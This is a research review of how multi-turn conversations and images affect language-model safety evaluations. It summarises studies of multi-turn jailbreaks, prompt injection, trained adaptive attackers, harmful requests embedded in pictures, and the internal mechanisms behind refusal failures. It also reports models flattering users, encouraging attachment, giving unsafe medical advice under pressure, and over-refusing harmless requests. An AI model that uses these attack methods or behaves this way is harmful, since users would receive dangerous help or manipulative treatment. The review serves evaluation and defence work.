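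The card shows the multi-turn results in a chart and gives no rates in the text, which describes Astra as an improvement over earlier models. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training, and they were quite different from the ones it trained against, so the improvement is unlikely to come from familiarity with particular attacks. The test ran without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

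The card does give figures for a related threat, prompt injection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to redirect the model. OpenAI averages these results over individual queries, and on that measure the rate at which the model resisted attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one. A measure that required the model to resist all 100 attempts would therefore show a gain of almost 80 points instead of under four. The real difference would probably be smaller, because some attacks are harder to resist than others.

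### Adaptation without a longer conversation

An attacker can use what they learn from a model's replies to write a better opening message instead of continuing the conversation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a small language model to write test messages, rewarding it when the target model misbehaved. On a task about harmful output, an untrained version succeeded 1.7% to 6.8% of the time against five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained version succeeded 59.5% to 96.0% of the time, still writing only one message per test.

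Adaptation can therefore greatly raise the violation rate without any conversation. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of retries, because the training used a few thousand queries to the target model. A cleaner test would give the non-adaptive attacker the same number of queries and count its best result.

Huang and colleagues also trained attackers to write two messages instead of one. On the harmful-output task, the second message made almost no difference for Mistral 7B and lowered the success rate for the other four models. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rate fell from 96.0% to 30.1%. This probably reflects a weaker attacker rather than a safer model. The team suggests that it is hard to determine during training which of several messages led to a success, and that the attacker starts out biased towards direct approaches. On another task,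 which tested whether a model would forget preferences the user had stated earlier, two messages worked better than one for all five models.

A multi-turn violation rate therefore depends on both the model's weakness and the attacker's skill at conversation. A fixed script, such as those in SafeDialBench, keeps the conversation history but prevents the attacker from adapting to the model's replies.

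### The same request with and without its history

The most direct test of accumulated context keeps the final request fixed and changes what comes before it. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in adversarial conversations and found that the history affected whether the model complied. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, removing the history and leaving only repeated single queries lowered the attack's success rate by 25.5%, more than any other change tested. Most of the successful attacks did not need the history, though. The full attack succeeded 94% of the time, and repeated single queries still succeeded about 70% of the time, whether the 25.5% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points.

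*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 195 everyday tasks in which the user means no harm, but something earlier in the task makes a later request risky. Each task has three or four turns, usually with photographs. The researchers then merged the user's messages and images from each task into one message, in the original order. If spreading information over several turns made models less safe, merging it should have helped. The share of cases handled safely rose for seven of the 16 models and fell for nine, with an average drop of 1.2 points.

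For ten of the models, the change was under three points, about as much as some models varied between repeat runs. The larger changes ranged from a gain of 6.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to a loss of 10.8 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash. After merging, the models also had only one reply in which they could give unsafe advice, compared with three or four in the full conversation, but they were still no safer on average. In these tasks, neither the extra turns nor the extra chances to fail had a consistent effect.

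Deng and colleagues also gave four models the same final request and varied whether the user had already dealt with the earlier hazard. All four advised going ahead more often when the hazard was gone. A safe assistant should do this, so the result complicates the view that context simply weakens safeguards. A model that ignored the conversation history might resist some attacks better, but it would also miss dangers that only the history reveals.

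*Useless but Safe?* (2026) separates the effect of a conversation's information from the effect of its format by giving 14 models the same queries in three forms: an initial message, a single prompt that spells out everything, and a conversation in which the user clarifies what they want. Thirteen of the models were at least as helpful in the conversation as on the complete prompt. For gpt-oss-120B, the helpfulness score was 52.5% in conversation and 25.2% on the complete prompt. Conversation can evidently make a model more helpful even when one message could have supplied the same information. The drop in safety from the initial message to the full conversation was smallest for Claude models and larger for Qwen 3 and OLMo 3.

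### Matching the requests and the grading

Cisco's study used two prompt banks, but *MultiBreak* (2026) starts from the same harmful aims in both the single-turn and multi-turn formats and allows one attempt at each. Its multi-turn success rate was still higher, which is evidence that differences in subject matter do not fully explain the increase.

The match is incomplete, because an automated prompt writer produced the single-turn attacks, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. *MultiBreak* also examines the categories with the lowest single-turn success rates and finds higher rates in six-turn conversations. Those increases are weaker evidence, because some categories will score unusually low by chance, and their rates would tend to rise on a second measurement even if the format made no difference.

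*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn methods and found that the search budget and the evaluator both substantially changed the reported success rates.

Both formats need the same grader, but that may not be enough, because the grader's errors could differ between them. A tester could check this by having people grade a sample of replies from each format. Removing the earlier turns before grading would hide the format, but the grader could then miss replies that are harmful only because of what the user said before. The tester also needs to control for whether scores count replies or conversations. Reporting both the share of replies that break the policy and the share of conversations with at least one such reply would show how much of a difference between formats comes from that choice.

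### Whether safety training contains too few conversations

If accumulated context does weaken some models, one reason may be that their safety training consisted mostly of single prompts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *SaFeR-Steer* that single-turn data and dialogues built from fixed templates still dominate such training. If this explanation is right, training on conversations should reduce failures in conversations more than the same amount of single-turn training would.

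Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, tested the first part of that prediction. They had an attacking model hold conversations of up to five turns with a target model, trained both on the results, and repeated the cycle three times. They also changed the training algorithm to score earlier replies by how the conversation turned out, whereas many previous methods had trained only on the last reply. This penalizes the target model for replies that look harmless but lead to trouble later.

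The table gives violation rates before and after training. CoSafe is a set of test conversations, and BeaverTails is the single-turn test.

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own attacker, conversations | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe, conversations | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails, single prompts | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |

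The gains also held against two multi-turn attack methods not used in training. Zephyr's violation rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% with one and from 57.5% to 19.5% with the other. The evidence on wrongful refusals is less clear, because the paper's main results table shows them falling for both models while its text reports a 5.62% increase.

The single-turn results make it harder to confirm that a shortage of conversations in safety training was the main problem. If it was, training on conversations should have helped much more in conversations than on single prompts. Zephyr's violation rate fell by about the same proportion on single prompts (53%) as on CoSafe (54%), and Llama 2's fell somewhat more in conversations (61%) than on single prompts (52%). These results fit almost as well with the simpler idea that the two models needed more safety training of any kind.

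A control model trained with the same algorithm and the same amount of single-turn data would help settle the question. The paper's closest comparison is with MART, an earlier method that Guo and colleagues describe as focused on single-round dialogue. MART lowered Zephyr's violation rate against MTSA's attacker to 48.5%, a reduction roughly half as large as MTSA's. But MART also uses a different algorithm, so the rest of MTSA's improvement could come from the multi-turn conversations, the algorithm or both.

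Later studies also report that models became safer after training on conversations. Hu and colleagues trained two small vision-language models using attacks that adapted to the models as they learned. The larger model's safety score rose from 24.66 to 64.89 on multi-turn tests and from 56.21 to 87.89 on single-turn tests, narrowing the gap between formats from about 32 points to 23. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that training with 11,270 dialogues containing several images cut attack success by over 10% on two 7-billion-parameter models. *TRACE* (2026), an August paper unrelated to Li and colleagues' October paper of the same name, reports lower attack success for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B after training on how whole conversations develop.

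The October paper *TRACE* provides the best evidence against the idea that models fail in conversations simply because their training data contains too few of them. Li and colleagues trained only on single requests, each paired with a safe answer and an unsafe one, but changed which words in the answers the training emphasised. Across five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and seven multi-turn attack methods, the average attack success rate was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous training methods. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 1.23 points. Single-turn data can evidently improve safety in conversations more than it did under earlier training methods.

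Their theory also specifies when such training should carry over:

multi-turn risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the original model's total risk in the conversations under study, and ρ is the share of that risk for which training included a single request with the same harmful intent. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers to those requests, ε measures how differently the model may behave when the same intent appears in a conversation, and L is any risk that training adds elsewhere. With invented values of ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is about half of B. If ε rises to 1, the bound equals B, whatever the value of ρ.

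On this account, a lack of conversations in training matters most when the model processes a request made in conversation very differently from the same request made directly. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained model is safer than the original, because B measures the original model in conversations that the trained model produces, and the original might have produced different ones.

All of these training experiments used fairly small open models, and MTSA's two target models date from 2023. The closest evidence for a current frontier model is OpenAI's report that new robustness training made GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This is evidence that training can reduce failures in conversations, but it does not isolate the effect of adding conversations to the training data.

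## Harm that builds up in ordinary conversations

Conversations can go wrong even when nobody is trying to get a harmful reply and no single message is clearly harmful. A user's situation may become clear only gradually, or a chatbot may encourage a dependence that one reply alone would not create.

Suppose that, in one conversation, a man asks a chatbot for a polite way to cancel dinner with friends, an email telling his manager he will be away for a while, and advice on finding his dog a permanent new home. He then thanks the chatbot and adds that things will be easier for everyone now. Each message is routine, and a helpful answer to any of them would pass a single-turn test. Together, they show a man withdrawing from friends and work, giving away a pet and hinting that he is a burden, all of which can be warning signs of suicide. A safe reply to the last message would ask how he is and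 point him towards support.

A grader who sees each message alone with its reply would record no violations in four replies, but one who reads the whole conversation would mark the cheerful "you're welcome" at the end as a failure.

The same four messages could come from someone about to take a job abroad. A model that treated every cancelled dinner as an emergency would be intrusive and usually wrong. A good test therefore needs conversations with and without a real emergency, and the grader has to judge each reply by what the model could have known when it replied.

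### How OpenAI tests for implicit risk

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and others about violence. Usually no single message reveals what the user may intend, but the wider conversation can make it clear. The model has to detect ambiguous signals and calm the situation. OpenAI also ran the test with "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from different conversations. This could help when a person hints at trouble in one chat and asks for something related in another.

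OpenAI reports significant gains on every set of conversations, but it plots the rates in a chart without stating them in the text. The results can help someone choose between OpenAI's models, but they do not show how much a single-turn score would have overstated Astra's safety, because the test has no single-turn counterpart.

Recent models passed almost everything in OpenAI's Standard evaluations, so the scores no longer differed enough to compare them. OpenAI therefore moved towards conversations with its Production Benchmarks, a set that represents difficult examples from real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, shows that the August version of GPT-5 failed 12.6% of the cases about self-harm intent and 34.7% of those about threatening harassment.

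OpenAI built the second set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. That choice alone would produce a gap between the two tests, so the gap is not necessarily due to moving from single prompts to conversations. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 single prompts, or 2%. If a tester keeps those 20 and adds 80 that the model handled correctly, the failure rate rises to 20%, although every item is still a single prompt. OpenAI warns that error rates on the harder set do not represent average traffic. The harder set may also be becoming less useful, since *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, judges that Astra has saturated every category except gore.

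*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI publication among the reports that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI has since changed both its models and its tests. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress. OpenAI reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. On the Production Benchmarks, the failure rate for self-harm intent fell from 12.6% to 6.7%. ChatGPT also now encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions.

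In the newer tests, a simulated user talks to the model at length about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and responds to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for ChatGPT's August models, reports results for these tests and for the Production Benchmarks, in which the conversation is fixed and only the last reply is scored. The table shows failure rates on self-harm.

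| Model | Fixed conversation, final reply | Evolving conversation, all replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 6.8% | 8.9% |

On the fixed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol looked about as safe as the June model it replaced. In the evolving ones, it failed three times as often as the June model, a difference OpenAI describes as statistically significant. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in online experiments with the model, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so they may exaggerate a weakness that ordinary users rarely encounter.

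The second column shows the percentage of replies, not conversations, that were unsafe. With ten replies per conversation, a rate of 9.9% could mean that about 10% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, if the failures all fall in the same conversations, or 65%, if they occur independently.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI. The two smaller GPT-6 models showed no significant change from their predecessors.

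### Flattery and attachment in real chats

EUDAIMONIA covers a slower kind of harm, in which a chatbot encourages people to treat it as a person, become attached to it or keep talking longer than is good for them. Huang and colleagues wrote a design code with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. A model breaks the code if, for example, it offers unprompted flattery or presents itself as a replacement for human company. Earlier research links such behaviours to risk, but a violation does not mean that a user came to harm.

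The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The opening-turn test has 969 first messages, 322 of them real and 647 rewritten from real ones. Each message has one or more checks, 3,147 in all, for whether the reply breaks a particular requirement. The multi-turn test has 229 real conversations of two to five turns, with 728 checks. In every conversation, ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirements but a later one did.

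In the multi-turn test, each model receives the real conversation up to a given user message, including ChatGPT's original replies, and writes the next reply. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the results. A model fails a check if any of its replies in the conversation breaks the requirement. The table shows eight of the 15 models run on both tests.

| Model | Opening-turn checks violated | Multi-turn checks violated |
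|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 54.7% | 52.2% |

The rate rose for 13 of the 15 models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all 15, the share of conversations with at least one violation was higher than the share of opening messages with one. The large increases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come mainly from flattery and casual, human-sounding speech, so they are not evidence that these models become dangerous in the way Anthropic's self-harm tests measure.

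Conversation length alone does not explain the increases. The models wrote about 2.4 replies per conversation, so they had more than two chances to violate each check. Huang and colleagues also chose these conversations because ChatGPT eventually failed in them. The mix of requirements differs between the two tests as well, with checks for tactics that prolong a conversation making up 26% of the multi-turn test and 16% of the opening-turn test.

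A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating what happens as a chat continues. It used 90 of the opening messages and three older models, and a simulated user continued each conversation for three more exchanges. The simulated user had no information about the design code and was not trying to cause a violation. When the first reply met a requirement, a later reply broke it 45.9% of the time.

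Most of that figure comes from the models having more chances to fail. Among these cases, the violation rate per reply rose only from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth, so the models got somewhat worse as the chat went on but were already failing often at the second turn. The messages also tend to provoke these behaviours, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. Still, a test that stops after the first reply misses both the failures caused by accumulated context and those that come from extra chances, and the difference matters little to the person using the chatbot.

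### Teenagers and patients

Whether a request is safe can depend on who is asking and what they have already said. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this with 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn conversations. A language model drafted the scenarios and researchers reviewed them. The user's messages are fixed in advance.

In one conversation, a teenager measures their support for a livestreamer by how much they donate. They feel they need to send more gifts whenever they drop on the fan leaderboard, and then admit to borrowing from a classmate and secretly using family money. In the last message, they mention only that the stream starts again tonight and that they want to recover their rank. Any keen fan could have written that message, but a safe reply has to take account of the debt the teenager mentioned earlier.

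Claude Opus 4.8 scored each single-turn reply or whole conversation from −2 to +2. A negative score means the tested model made the risky course easier to some degree. The table shows the share of negative scores for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Single-turn | Four-turn |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 35.5% | 13.0% |
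| DeepSeek 7B | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.9% | 93.0% |

Nine of the 13 models did worse in conversations and four did better. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place to first by average score. As Wang and colleagues point out, the two halves contain different items, so the differences do not measure the effect of adding turns. The rates are probably also too high. A person who scored 150 of the same replies and conversations disagreed with the automatic judge on 40, and the judge had given the lower score in 38 of those. All 13 are fairly small open-weight models, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

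Models scored negatively in 70% of conversations where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to it, but in only 32% of those where the user used protective information for a harmful purpose. GLM-4-32B, which had the best overall result in conversations, still scored negatively in six of the ten that relied on a relationship. An average over conversations can hide a type that a model handles badly, just as an average over single prompts can.

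Patients also reveal things gradually, and those who get a refusal may ask again. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extended 466 health questions into four-turn conversations. Another model played the patient and tried to obtain harmful medical information, so the test is adversarial, although it imitates familiar kinds of patients. The table shows the share of unsafe replies at each turn.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
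|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were statistically indistinguishable on the first turn, but by the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini was giving unsafe replies 19 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer under pressure, and the share of its replies that pointed out the manipulation rose from 0.9% on the first turn to 38.8% on the fourth.

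Much of the change did not require skilled attackers. When Sheoran and Hao used follow-up messages written in advance, without regard to the model's answers, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate still rose from 34.5% to 58.6%. The grader was given only the latest message and its reply, so these figures cover replies that looked unsafe without the history. It would have rated the chatbot that helped rehome the dog as safe. GPT-4o-mini both played the patient and graded the replies, which may have biased the scores.

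*JMedEthicBench* (2026), an adversarial test of medical ethics in Japanese, found a decline across a wider range of models. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, with most of the drop on the second. Models specialised for medicine did worst, scoring below 4.0 by the third turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided such a decline in *MultiTurnPSB*.

### Rankings and rates

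Single-turn scores still help predict how models behave in longer conversations. In EUDAIMONIA's experiment with a simulated user, models that broke a requirement in their first reply broke it again within three exchanges 82.4% of the time. Models whose first reply met the requirement went on to break it 45.9% of the time. Single prompts can also expose serious weaknesses. On the adolescent benchmark's single-turn items about meeting online contacts and other unfamiliar people in person, 79% of replies received negative scores.

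The two benchmarks also rank models in a similar order in both formats. The rank correlation is 0.73 across 15 models in EUDAIMONIA and 0.732 across 13 in the adolescent benchmark. Both use Spearman's coefficient, which compares each model's place in one ranking with its place in the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two places. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (Ties require a small adjustment.)

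The formula uses only the models' ranks, not their violation rates. Suppose three models have single-turn violation rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is 1 whether their rates in conversations are 2%, 3% and 4% or 40%, 60% and 80%. Even a perfect correlation therefore doesn't show whether single-turn rates are close to the rates in conversations or far below them.

A single-turn rate can reveal little about the rate in conversations. GLM-4-32B and DeepSeek 7B had similar shares of negative scores on the adolescent benchmark's single prompts (35.5% and 37.8%) but very different shares in its conversations (13% and 51%). In EUDAIMONIA, the average violation rate across the 15 models rose from 37.5% to 47.4%, and the correlation does not reflect this increase.

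Models can also change rank substantially despite a correlation of 0.73. The average model moved about two places in each benchmark. In EUDAIMONIA, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 13th of the 15 models, while GPT-4o rose from tenth to fourth. A buyer who chose Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-4o for its lower opening-turn rate would have picked the model with the much higher rate in conversations.

Much of the agreement in the adolescent benchmark comes from its weakest models, since the same four rank last in both formats. Among the other nine, which a buyer would be more likely to consider, the correlation is only about 0.2. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but this suggests that single-turn scores are more useful for identifying very poor models than for choosing between decent ones. The full correlations are also imprecise. With 13 or 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs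 from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the close match between the two results is partly luck.

Rankings are useful for drawing up a shortlist, and they change little when the grader changes. Huang and colleagues rescored the first replies with two other judges and got nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96, even though one judge raised some models' violation rates by more than 12 points. But a hospital deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough for patients needs to know how often it will fail, as well as whether it fails less than a competitor. In the medical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked ahead of GPT-4.1-mini on both the first reply and the fourth, but the gap between them grew from 3 percentage points to 75.

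## How an image can carry a harmful request

When a user attaches a picture, it may contain part of the request. The same typed question can be safe with one picture and dangerous with another, and a text-only test cannot detect the difference.

### Four kinds of input

The table lists four ways a picture and a message can be harmful, with harmless or abstract examples. The traffic light example comes from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has separate categories for the first, third and fourth.

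| Kind of input | Example | What a text-only test could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text beside an irrelevant image | A request the model should refuse, with a photo of a beach | Whether the model refuses the text, but not whether the photo changes its answer |
| Written words shown as a picture | A photo of a shop sign, with "Please translate this" | Nothing, unless the tester types out the words in the picture |
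| Harmful image with neutral text | A photo of a hateful poster, with "Describe the objects" | Nothing |
| Image and text that are harmful only together | A photo of a red traffic light, with "Can I cross now?" | Nothing, unless the tester describes the scene in words |

A model can sometimes reply safely to a request that includes a harmful image. In *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people rate each image, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material, such as a question about when a violent historical event took place, touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent and deserves a helpful reply. No pair with clearly unsafe text was acceptable as a whole, but some pairs with an unsafe image were. A tester can therefore judge a pair with clearly unsafe text from the text alone, but a pair with an unsafe image needs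 a grader who looks at the image and text together.

### From pixels to a reply

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use in experiments, handles a picture in four steps:

1. A vision encoder divides the picture into a grid of 576 squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers describing its content.
2. A small neural network called a projector converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words.
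3. The converted vectors, known as image tokens, join the vectors for the user's words in a single sequence.
4. The language model processes the sequence layer by layer. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the last position determines how the reply begins.

If the picture comes before the question, the image tokens cannot depend on the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in two open models in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. When they swapped the question, the image tokens stayed exactly the same. The model can relate the picture to the question only at positions after the picture.

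Developers usually build such a system around a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. They first train only the projector on captioned pictures, so that the language model can predict each caption from the image tokens. They then train the projector and the language model together on questions and instructions about pictures.

Neither training stage necessarily teaches the model to refuse. Caption training rewards image tokens that help the language model name a knife in a photo, but does not require those tokens to resemble the vector for the word "knife". If the model's refusals depend on patterns that words produce, a picture could convey the same meaning through a different pattern, and the model would understand it well enough to answer but fail to refuse. Researchers call the distance between the two kinds of pattern the modality gap.

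Models handle images differently. MiniGPT-4 replaces the simple projector with a component that extracts a smaller set of features. Gemma-3-12B uses 256 tokens per image, while InternVL3-8B uses up to 1,792. Companies mostly do not disclose how their closed models handle images. The experiments on internal representations described below all use open models, so their results may not apply to closed ones.

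### Does a wider gap mean weaker refusals?

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the gap in a handful of open models. Their measure adds up the difference at every layer:

gap = log Σₖ FID(image tokens at layer k, text tokens at layer k)

FID is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of vectors, based on their averages and spread. Models with a wider gap gave unsafe replies to more of the 750 harmful requests (correlation 0.71). The gap after caption training had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate of unsafe replies.

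This evidence is weak. A correlation of that size across five or six models is compatible with no relationship. The five unmodified models in the paper's table of gap measurements also come from only three rounds of caption training. The models differ in size and training data, either of which could affect safety.

Yang and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They repeated caption training with a penalty on the average squared distance between image and text tokens, which narrowed the gap without adding safety data. The table shows the share of unsafe replies from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The text-only column comes from Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA.

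| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5, narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a related web image | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful requests written as pictures | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The penalty removed about two fifths of the difference from the text-only rate on web images, but almost none on written words. Yet the explanation should work best on written words, because Vicuna refuses nearly all of the same requests when they are given as text. The result varies by model. For ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but different training data, the penalty cut unsafe replies to written words from 46.9% to 35.1%.

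Narrowing the gap can therefore make a model safer, but the gap explains only part of the problem. Some of the remaining difference may come from LLaVA's image training rather than from the input image. Vicuna did not have that training, which could have weakened LLaVA's refusals even for plain text.

### A picture with nothing in it

Adding an irrelevant picture can make a model refuse more or less often, so the modality gap, which alone would predict fewer refusals, is not the whole explanation. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to harmful and harmless requests. They tested 17 open models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, for 22 settings in all. The image made the model refuse more in ten settings and less in seven, with no clear change in the other five. For Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals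 of harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6% in the Instruct version and fell from 50.8% to 27.8% in the Thinking version.

The researchers also altered the internal states of some of the models. On 100 harmless requests, the blank image raised the Instruct version's refusals from 44 to 81. The researchers then measured the average change that the image made to the model's internal state at the last position. Adding this change without the image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and removing it when the image was present cut them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

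An image can therefore change whether a model refuses a request even when the image carries no information, but the modality gap does not predict whether the model will refuse more or less often. Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not explain why some models became stricter and others looser.

### Strengthening the risk signal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, measured how similar individual image tokens in Qwen2-VL were to the model's own vectors for words such as "violence" and "illegal". The image tokens were less similar to these risk words in successful attacks than in attacks the model refused, and the difference grew in later layers.

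That is a correlation, and differences between the pictures could explain it. A clear photo of a weapon may both resemble the word "weapon" more closely and be easier to recognise as dangerous.

The team then intervened by adding risk words to the image tokens that already resembled them:

h′ = h + Σₖ sₖ × uₖ ÷ ‖uₖ‖

Here h is an image token, uₖ is the vector for a risk word, ‖uₖ‖ is that vector's length, and sₖ is the similarity between h and uₖ. The sum includes only words whose similarity passes a threshold. On MM-SafetyBench, which puts the harmful part of a request into the image, Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate fell from 49.38% to 4.71%. Both figures come from the paper's detailed results, though its main text gives the second as 0%. The tested models' general ability scores hardly changed, but those scores do not measure over-refusal.

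The intervention suggests that these models can refuse once the image tokens resemble words for danger. It doesn't establish that a weak resemblance caused the original failures, since a strong enough warning might prompt a refusal whatever the cause. All the models also ran with a system prompt that listed unsafe subjects and included an instruction to refuse anything related, so the added words may have triggered that instruction rather than refusals learned in training.

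The paper's numbers also need replication. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the attack success rate after the intervention is 15.3% of the original rate in each of the six risk categories, whether the original rate was 2% or 50%. Separate measurements would almost never produce the same ratio in every category.

### Where the hazard gets lost

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B process the fourth kind of input. They built 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red or a laundry detergent pod in place of food on a child's saucer. Another 57 pairs keep the image and change one word of the request. The models answered yes or no to whether each combination of image and request was safe.

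In 78 cases, a model judged an unsafe image to be safe. In 61 of those, it correctly answered a separate question about the dangerous detail, so an inability to recognize the detail was rarely the problem. But a question such as "Is the item on the saucer a laundry detergent pod?" tells the model what to look for, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model noticed the hazard while judging safety.

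To find where the judgment forms, the researchers copied internal states from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version and measured how far the verdict moved:

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) ÷ (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P is the probability that the model answers "safe". Recovery is 0 if the copied state has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the safe verdict.

| Copied state | Stage of processing | Mean recovery on image pairs |
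|---|---|---|
| Image tokens for the changed region | Early layers | 0.34–0.57 |
| Text after the image | Middle layers, at its peak | 0.59–0.94 |
| Last position | From 54–70% of the way through | 0.91–0.96 |

Copying the same number of random image tokens gave at most 0.02. Information about the hazard therefore passes from the image to the text that follows it, and from there to the last position. Experiments that blocked connections between positions supported this route. Blocking the connections from the image tokens to the text after them left only 24–56% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts, whereas blocking only their connections to the last position left at least 92%.

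When the models could see a hazard but judged it safe, the change in the image affected the image tokens as strongly as in pairs the models got right. It affected the text after the image only 9–20% as much as in those pairs, but 75–85% as much when the question was about the detail instead of safety.

These comparisons are correlational, but a further intervention supports them. The researchers increased attention from the text to the image tokens that pushed most strongly towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 such missed hazards, while the best alternative they tried recovered 18. Correct verdicts rose from 66 to 93 out of 180 image pairs.

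The study also gives some reason to doubt that pictures bypass what a model has learned about dangerous text. A single direction in the model's internal state controlled the verdict whether the pair differed in its image or its words, and a direction estimated from changed images also altered verdicts on changed words. Once the hazard reached the last position, the models handled it in much the same way whether it came from a picture or a word.

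These results all concern yes-or-no judgments, not refusals of malicious requests. But pushing the models along the same direction also made risk warnings more common in their ordinary written answers, raising the rate from 42–53% to 60–82%, so the judgments are somewhat related to what the models tell users.

### Failing to read or combine the inputs

A model might also fail because it misreads the picture or does not work out what the picture and the words mean together. On this account, its ability to refuse is intact, but it does not detect the harmful request.

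Palaskar and colleagues tested this with 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written messages. Models had to classify the image alone, the text alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. The table shows how often the models were right.

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Image and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 70.7% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
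| Gemini 2.5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.8% | 75.2% | 60.8% |

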